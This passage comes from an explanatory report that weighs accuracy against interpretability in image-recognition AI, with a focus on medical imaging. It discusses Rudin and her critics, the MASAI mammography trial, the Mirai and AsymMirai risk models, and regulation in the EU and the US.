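The tabular evidence therefore supports interpretable image models only after the pixels have been turned into meaningful features. Concept bottleneck models use a CNN to turn pixels into concepts, and their final step can then be as simple as a linear model on tabular data. This approach did not reduce accuracy on knee X-rays, but the CNN is still opaque.

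### The critics of the myth argument

Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, take the trade-off to mean only that for some real tasks, making a model perform better necessarily makes it less explainable. Rudin denies that a trade-off is always necessary, but has not ruled out that some field might require a complete black box, despite not having come across one. These positions are compatible, so the dispute is largely about how common tasks with a trade-off are and whether image recognition is one of them.

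Crook and colleagues think accuracy and interpretability probably do conflict, because recognising images depends on "hidden patterns", complex combinations of inputs that are hard to state simply. Rudin replies to this kind of argument that if a pattern helps a black box, an interpretable model might also find and use it. Crook and colleagues answer that researchers spent decades designing image features by hand, and networks that learned their own features then outperformed those using hand-designed ones. People recognise faces easily but cannot explain how in terms of pixels, and there may be too many useful features to write down.

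This history is strong evidence against fully transparent image models, but weaker evidence against ProtoPNet or CHiQPM, which also learn their features and restrict only how the last steps use them. These models lose little accuracy because they leave most of the network unrestricted, but for the same reason they explain only part of it.

Crook and colleagues make three objections to the Rashomon argument:

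- Rudin does not establish that Rashomon sets are usually large, or that large ones contain simple models.
- Decision trees and similar models may stop being understandable if they have to grow very large to be accurate.
- Knowing that a good interpretable model exists does not help anyone find it, and finding the best decision tree is a notoriously hard computing problem.

The first objection to Rudin's general claim is fair, but Semenova and colleagues state conditions under which a large set must contain simple models. We lack evidence that those conditions hold for images. Whether the third objection holds depends on the problem, since the algorithm that produced the three arrest rules found the best possible list in under a minute.

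Interpretable models might also be more accurate because they overfit less, as the eye-colour rule did. Crook and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that neural networks often do not overfit even when they have more parameters than training examples. If so, restricting a CNN would reduce overfitting less than the lookup table example implies.

They also defend post-hoc explanations, partly because Grad-CAM passed Adebayo and colleagues' sanity check, but a method can pass that check and still be unfaithful.

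### Are more accurate vision models harder to understand?

Researchers can also test for a trade-off by comparing networks that nobody designed to be interpretable. Three such studies measured different things and reached different answers.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, measured how well people could predict what a unit responds to. They showed participants images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then asked which of two new images would activate it more, so guessing would be right half the time. They collected more than 120,000 answers about 767 units in nine models, including CNNs and transformers. Neither larger models nor larger training sets made units easier to predict. Units in the newer models were no easier to predict than those in InceptionV1, and units in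 the latest designs seemed harder to predict than those in older ones.

This is some evidence for a trade-off, but the comparison included only nine models, which differed in architecture and training as well as accuracy. The test also covers only single units, so a network that spreads each concept over several units would score badly even if a sparse autoencoder could separate the concepts cleanly.

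Fel, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared the image regions that mattered to a network with the regions that people had found important for recognising the same object. Across 84 networks trained on ImageNet, they found a trade-off between accuracy and agreement with people, with the most accurate networks increasingly unlike people. But when they trained networks to match the human regions as well as the labels, both agreement and accuracy improved. The trade-off among existing networks therefore came at least partly from how engineers had trained them.

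Agreement with people also differs from being understandable. A network might rely on a bird's head, as a person would, but use it in a way nobody can follow. It might also rely on an unexpected cue that is easy to understand once pointed out, such as the fingers that BagNets used to recognise a tench.

Shen, Qi and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Enhancing Pre-trained Representation Classifiability can Boost its Interpretability*. They measured how much information the features produced by trained vision models keep when translated into terms people can interpret. Features that were better for classification also lost less information. Training the features to lose less could improve classification further.

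This measure favours features whose information can be expressed in named concepts or similar terms, whether or not a person could predict any single unit's behaviour. It also depends on the translation being sound. Panousis and Marcos's tests of CLIP scores on birds show that high accuracy after translation does not prove that the terms mean what their names suggest.

The three findings can all be true. Newer networks may have less readable units and rely on different parts of an image than people do, while their features as a whole contain more information that people could name. The less readable units are a concern for anyone tracing a circuit unit by unit, as Olah and colleagues did, while the nameable information matters more to anyone building a concept model on top of a trained network.

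### Which network is the fair comparison?

Even if researchers agree on how to measure interpretability, the loss in accuracy depends on which network they use for comparison. A B-cos ResNet-50 was 0.2 percentage points less accurate on ImageNet than an ordinary ResNet-50 with the same standard training. It was 5.0 points less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 trained for longer.

The first comparison is the right one for measuring how the B-cos calculation itself affects accuracy. A hospital choosing between products would instead compare the best interpretable network it could get with the best opaque one, however each was trained. In Böhle and colleagues' comparison of B-cos and ordinary CNNs, the best B-cos network reached 80.2% accuracy and the best ordinary one 84.1%, a gap of 3.9 points. Part of this gap may exist because engineers have spent far more time improving ordinary CNNs.

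A weak baseline can also hide a loss of accuracy. Rudin complains that researchers tune their own methods carefully and their competitors' poorly, which creates an illusion of progress. The complaint is about black boxes, but a weak baseline can also make an interpretable design look good by comparison, as with OPAL's gain over an ordinary ResNet-50 on birds.

### Does development time count?

An interpretable model may need much more work to match a black box's performance. Crook and colleagues therefore treat time as a third part of the trade-off, alongside performance and explainability. In a fixed amount of time, developers have to give up some of one to get more of the other, but with more time they may be able to improve both.

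Billa and colleagues measured part of this extra computing time and call it an "interpretability tax". Their method for finding the smallest accurate decision trees took about 100 times as long as the ordinary method. The resulting trees were much smaller but, if anything, slightly less accurate. For a small table, this may mean minutes instead of seconds, which hardly matters. The extra time can be longer for image models. QPM's search for features took about 11 hours on ImageNet, on top of the training before and after it.

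Human labour can cost more than computing. The bird version of the concept bottleneck model uses 112 attributes, and labelling all 11,788 photographs for each one would take about 1.3 million labels. In medicine, experts might have to supply such labels.

Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more effort and expertise, but argues that the extra work is worthwhile in high-stakes decisions because using a flawed model would be worse. Crook and colleagues agree that such decisions justify the extra work, but object that Rudin compares a carefully built interpretable model with a black box that was explained with little care. A fair test would give equal time to a team building an interpretable model and a team analyzing how a black box works.

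A team with an ordinary CNN could also spend the time making it more accurate. Longer training raised an ordinary ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy by 4.8 points, more than most of the interpretable designs tested there lost. If effort is unlimited, a careful team may be able to close most of the gap between an interpretable CNN and an ordinary one. If both teams put in the same amount of effort, the gap may remain, because the ordinary network improves too.

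## When should a more accurate model be used even though it is opaque?

Suppose a hospital must choose between an opaque CNN and an interpretable one that makes slightly more mistakes. On ImageNet, accuracy was less than one percentage point lower than the opaque model's for CHiQPM and almost four points lower for the best B-cos network. In a programme that screens 100,000 people, losing one point of accuracy means that 1,000 more people get a wrong result.

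### The comparison with drugs

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has never insisted on explanations. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) repeats the best-known part of his argument, that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. If good results can justify prescribing a drug nobody can explain, they could also justify relying on an opaque model.

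London adds that a convincing explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing more tissue made cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually disproved this. London therefore wants hospitals to judge models by their tested accuracy, and calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless they bring some benefit that makes up for their extra errors.

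A high score alone is not enough reason to trust a model. London wants developers to test a model on data from several places and then compare it with current care in a trial. Hospitals should use it only for the task it was tested on, and keep checking it afterwards.

One well-known case seems to count against London. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the score to decide who needed intensive care might have withheld the treatment that was keeping them alive. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the weight for asthma. London replies that the network correctly predicted the risk of death under normal care, and that the mistake would be to use this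 prediction to decide who needs that care. That is true, but someone has to notice the difference, and a visible weight for asthma makes this much easier.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar case on Twitter in 2020. He asked readers to imagine having cancer and choosing between an AI surgeon that cures 90% of patients but cannot explain how it works and a human surgeon who cures 80%. He then asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. Most people would probably say no. But the example assumes that the cure rates are known and will hold for the next patient, which critics of opaque models doubt. It also compares an opaque machine with a person, whereas the hospital is choosing between two machines. Finally, the ten-point gap is much larger than the accuracy losses measured for the best interpretable CNNs.

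Like Lipton, Hinton has argued that people are opaque too. The University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* reports the example of a handwritten number.

Pedeferri's *Against Interpretability* (2021) summarises a more radical argument, which the philosopher Maya Krishnan published under the same title in 2020. Krishnan thinks that "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms, and that people want it mainly as a means to other ends, such as justifying an output, detecting bias and reconciling the output with human reasoning. If so, it may be better to pursue each end directly. For instance, a hospital worried about bias can compare a model's error rates for men and women without understanding how the model works.

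Much of the evidence on shortcuts supports Krishnan, since researchers usually discovered the shortcuts by testing the models. But comparing a model's performance across groups of patients can't reveal a problem in a group that nobody has thought to check. Pneumothorax patients without chest drains were once such a group.

### What a correct answer leaves out

*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* accepts that an unexplained model could be reliable, but objects that medicine also involves relations between people. Patients want answers to questions about their treatment, and an opaque model leaves some of them unanswered. A doctor who can't explain how lithium works can still explain why a patient should take it, by pointing to the symptoms and the diagnosis. If a CNN made the diagnosis, the doctor may not be able to give that explanation either. The doctor could still say that 30 of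 every 100 people with the same score turned out to have the disease. Some patients would accept that as a reason for a biopsy, but it gives them nothing specific to dispute.

Rudin argues that an interpretable model makes it much easier to detect possible bias and debate it. A second argument is that people can see what information an interpretable model leaves out. COMPAS, which American courts use to predict arrests, does not consider how serious the current crime is. Judges have to combine its prediction with the seriousness of the crime themselves, and some may not know that they need to because they can't read the model.

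The same problem arises with images. Suppose a radiologist knows that a woman has had surgery on one breast, and an opaque model gives her mammogram a high score. The radiologist can't tell whether the scar raised the score, and so doesn't know how much to discount the score. A model that showed which tissue raised the score would help, even if it didn't show why.

Rudin also worries that a company can profit from a black box without being responsible for each wrong prediction, which gives it less reason to be careful. During the 2018 California wildfires, a proprietary model that Google used rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding ash on their cars. Outsiders could not find out why because the model was secret.

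Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) argue in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that preferring the more accurate but opaque model may itself be a lethal prejudice. Patients benefit from a model only if doctors use its output well, and doctors may ignore or misuse a score they don't understand. A less accurate model that they understand could therefore lead to better care. This is possible, but it needs evidence from doctors at work. In the experiments on heat maps and prototypes, explanations often failed to help people spot wrong answers, although few of the participants were experts.

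In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity is a problem in medicine insofar as it prevents a model from working in new places or prevents doctors from making good decisions with it. This narrows the dispute to two problems that researchers can measure.

### Weighing one point of accuracy against a hidden fault

The choice depends on whether the opaque model's extra accuracy outweighs the risk of an undetected shortcut. In an invented example, an opaque model gives the right answer for 91% of 100,000 patients a year and an interpretable model for 90%, so the opaque model avoids 1,000 errors. But there is a 10% chance that the training images contain a shortcut. Engineers would find and remove it in the interpretable model but miss it for a year in the opaque one.

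| Situation | Chance that the fault remains | Extra errors if it does | Expected extra errors | Model with fewer expected errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild fault | 10% | 5,000 | 500 | Opaque |
| Severe fault | 10% | 20,000 | 2,000 | Interpretable |
| Severe fault, but outside testing catches three-quarters of such faults first | 2.5% | 20,000 | 500 | Opaque |

The opaque model is better whenever the expected extra errors are below 1,000. Good testing therefore weakens the case for interpretability, because it catches some of the faults that inspection would have found. The case is also weaker if inspection misses faults. This is a realistic worry, since the explanations of Hoffmann and colleagues' prototype network did not show that it relied on image compression. If engineers would notice only half of the severe faults in the interpretable model, choosing the opaque one would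 add 1,000 expected errors in the second row instead of 2,000, and the two models would be equally good.

The figures for hidden faults are guesses, since in practice nobody knows them before a model is in use. A hospital can still ask how much its patients and scanners differ from those in the training data, and how long it would take to notice a fault.

Some errors also do more harm than others. In the last row, suppose the 1,000 errors that the opaque model avoids are false alarms and the 500 it adds are missed cancers. The opaque model is then better only if a missed cancer is less than twice as bad as a false alarm, and few patients would agree that it is.

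### Does the choice need moral values?

Many philosophers conclude from cases like this that only moral values can settle the trade-off. Grote and Buchholz argue in *Shaking up the dogma* that facts about the task are sometimes enough. They say that a trade-off is genuine only if we cannot have both accuracy and interpretability, and if the choice between them is hard because each option is better in some relevant way.

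The first condition fails where a simple model is as accurate as a complex one, as with the three rules that matched COMPAS. The second fails where one aim clearly matters more. Their example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists treat its predictions as hypotheses to test by experiment and are far from understanding how proteins fold, so for now they should use the most accurate model.

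Grote and Buchholz admit that diagnosis from images is harder, because doctors need both accurate answers and a way to know when to distrust them. One of their suggestions is a prototype network that reads mammograms nearly as accurately as the best models. Another is to start with an opaque model, learn which parts of it matter, and build a simpler one.

These are sensible ways to shrink the trade-off, but "close" still leaves some patients with a wrong result. A hospital can measure how many cancers each model misses and how many false alarms it raises, but not how many false alarms are worth one missed cancer. Grote and Buchholz claim only that facts can settle some cases, and accept that others may still need moral values. Image-based diagnosis will often be one of those other cases.

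### A trial of AI in breast screening

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over part of this work. It used Transpara, which *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes as based on a convolutional neural network. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

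*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results. The counts in the table come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

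| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, and many Swedish regions have started to use it.

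The trial's main aim was to show that AI did not increase the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, a limit the researchers had set beforehand. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its aim without showing that AI reduces interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, notes that the 12% reduction was not statistically significant, though news reports often present it as an established benefit.

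The rise in the share of cancers found at screening was significant, but it may overstate the benefit. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, while only 11 fewer cancers appeared in the following two years. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening round, and some might never have caused harm. The position paper is more hopeful because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

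MASAI is close to the kind of trial that London asks for, and it supports using this CNN alongside radiologists. It doesn't show whether an interpretable model would have done worse, because the comparison was with radiologists alone. Radiologists could check the areas the software marked, and in an interview with AIhub, Rudin accepts black boxes in cases like this, where a person can verify the output afterwards. But nobody can check a low score in the same way. A low score means that only one radiologist reads the mammogram, and if that radiologist misses a tumour, the error may stay hidden until the woman has symptoms. Counting interval cancers is the best protection against this, but the count takes two years to collect.

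### Does the result carry over?

Trial results are less durable for software than for drugs, because a CNN's input changes with the scanner and its maker may change the network. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, and the older one to 87.1%. For interval cancers the shares were almost the same, at 44.5% and 45.0%. The newer version looks like an improvement for cancers found at screening, but the two versions would send different women to a second radiologist.

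A model's performance also depends on the scanners and patients. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google system on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The AI detected 54.1% of cancers, including many that appeared only later, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist. It correctly cleared slightly fewer healthy women (94.3% against 95.2%). The researchers then ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect care, and had to reset its thresholds because the new images differed too much from the old ones.

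MASAI had similar limits. It covered one country, one type of mammography machine and one AI system, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. England began a larger trial in November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the trial will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

### An opaque risk model and a simpler one

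Other models estimate the risk that a woman will develop breast cancer in the next few years. Radiologists can't check this prediction by looking for a tumour, because there may not be one yet, so the reasons behind the score matter more than in MASAI.

Mirai is a leading model of this kind, and it is opaque. Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), in *AsymMirai*, suspected that it relied largely on differences between the left and right breasts. They tested this by building a simpler model, with Rudin among the researchers. According to Health Tech World's *Researchers develop deep learning model to predict breast cancer*, AsymMirai keeps the first part of Mirai's network and replaces the rest with a direct comparison of tissue in the two breasts. The researchers ran both models on 210,067 mammograms from 81,824 patients:

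| Prediction | AUC of Mirai (95% interval) | AUC of AsymMirai (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer within one year | 0.84 (0.79 to 0.89) | 0.79 (0.73 to 0.85) |
| Cancer within five years | 0.71 (0.68 to 0.74) | 0.66 (0.63 to 0.69) |

Donnelly and colleagues say that AsymMirai, the simpler model, approximated Mirai's predictive power, but the differences were statistically significant and are not trivial. Out of every 100 pairs of women in which only one develops cancer within a year, Mirai gives the higher risk to the wrong woman in 16 and AsymMirai in 21.

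In return, AsymMirai shows where the two breasts differ most, so a doctor could discount the score if the highlighted tissue was an old scar. For 183 patients in whom the model kept highlighting the same tissue over time, its AUC for three-year risk was 0.92. This suggests that the highlighted location can help indicate when to trust the model, but the group is small, and Mirai might also do better on these patients than on others. AsymMirai is only partly transparent, because the features it compares come from a deep network.

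Whether to use a more accurate but opaque model depends on what happens after a high score. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports the ScreenTrustMRI trial, in which AI selected high-risk women whose mammograms had looked clear. Early detection failed less than a fifth as often among those who then had an MRI scan as among those who did not. If a high score leads only to a scan, doctors can use the scan to check the prediction, so a more accurate opaque model is easier to justify. If a high score led directly to preventive drugs or surgery, doctors would have much more need to know what raised it. The trial shows that MRI was valuable for the women the AI selected, but it does not show whether an interpretable model would have selected them less well.

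### Two proposed mandates

The stricter of Rudin's two proposed rules for high-stakes decisions would ban deploying a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A company that sold one anyway might be committing a form of false advertising. Since companies would lose licence fees, Rudin suggests paying the developers of interpretable models a lump sum and releasing the models to the public. Rudin concedes that the rule could discourage companies from useful work if governments applied it too broadly.

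This rule would not affect most of the CNNs discussed here. Mirai could stay on the market because it is more accurate than AsymMirai, and so could an ordinary ResNet-50, which is slightly more accurate than CHiQPM. The rule would matter more if "equally well" allowed a margin, as medical trials do. The MASAI trial allowed up to 20% more interval cancers before AI-supported screening would count as worse. A regulator could likewise set how much accuracy an interpretable model may lose and still count as equal, but choosing the margin would again require a moral judgement.

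Rudin's weaker rule would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Buyers could then decide whether the difference in accuracy justified using the black box. A seller might build a poor interpretable model to make its product look better, though Rudin expects the risk of criticism to discourage this. Independent researchers could also publish better results, as they did with AsymMirai. For images, this rule seems more useful than the stronger one, because it works whether or not interpretability reduces accuracy.

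### What the public prefers

Nussberger and colleagues asked 2,475 people about AI in a series of studies published in 2022. Participants valued interpretability in many uses of AI, and valued it more when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But when they had to choose between interpretability and accuracy, they put accuracy first, most strongly in those same situations.

In 2021, van der Veer and colleagues described two citizens' juries in England that spent several days hearing from experts and discussing whether a model's accuracy or its explanations matter more. The jurors preferred accuracy for the medical uses, which were diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys with patients. For hiring and for decisions about offenders, they thought explanations mattered at least as much.

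In Kim and colleagues' study of bird pictures, by contrast, participants were willing to give up a good deal of accuracy for explanations. But they had just used the explanations, and they were not thinking about their own health. In all this research, people responded to hypothetical choices in which the accuracy was certain, so the results do not show how much accuracy they would give up for protection against undiscovered faults.

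### What the law requires

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires a medical CNN to be inherently interpretable.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats AI in medical devices as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device, as is generally the case for mammography software. Makers must design such systems so that users can interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and known risks, and people must be able to oversee the system. A heat map or a well-tested confidence score might help makers meet these duties, but the Act does not prescribe a method.

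The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in some decisions and the main reasons for those decisions. This right applies to a separate list of uses, including some kinds of face recognition, but not to software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

The 2024 text of the EU AI Act applies the high-risk rules to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, the rules do not yet apply to mammography software in December 2026.

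An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. This restriction would probably not apply to MASAI, because a radiologist read every mammogram. Rudin complains that even where the law calls for an explanation, it is unclear whether the explanation has to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

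In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for evidence that a device is safe and effective, often through comparison with one already on the market. In nonbinding principles published in 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators encourage makers to tell users about a model's purpose, performance and limits and, when possible, how it reaches its results.

Under American law, some software that advises doctors can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if doctors can review the basis of its advice for themselves. Software that analyses medical images cannot use this exemption, however clear its explanations are.
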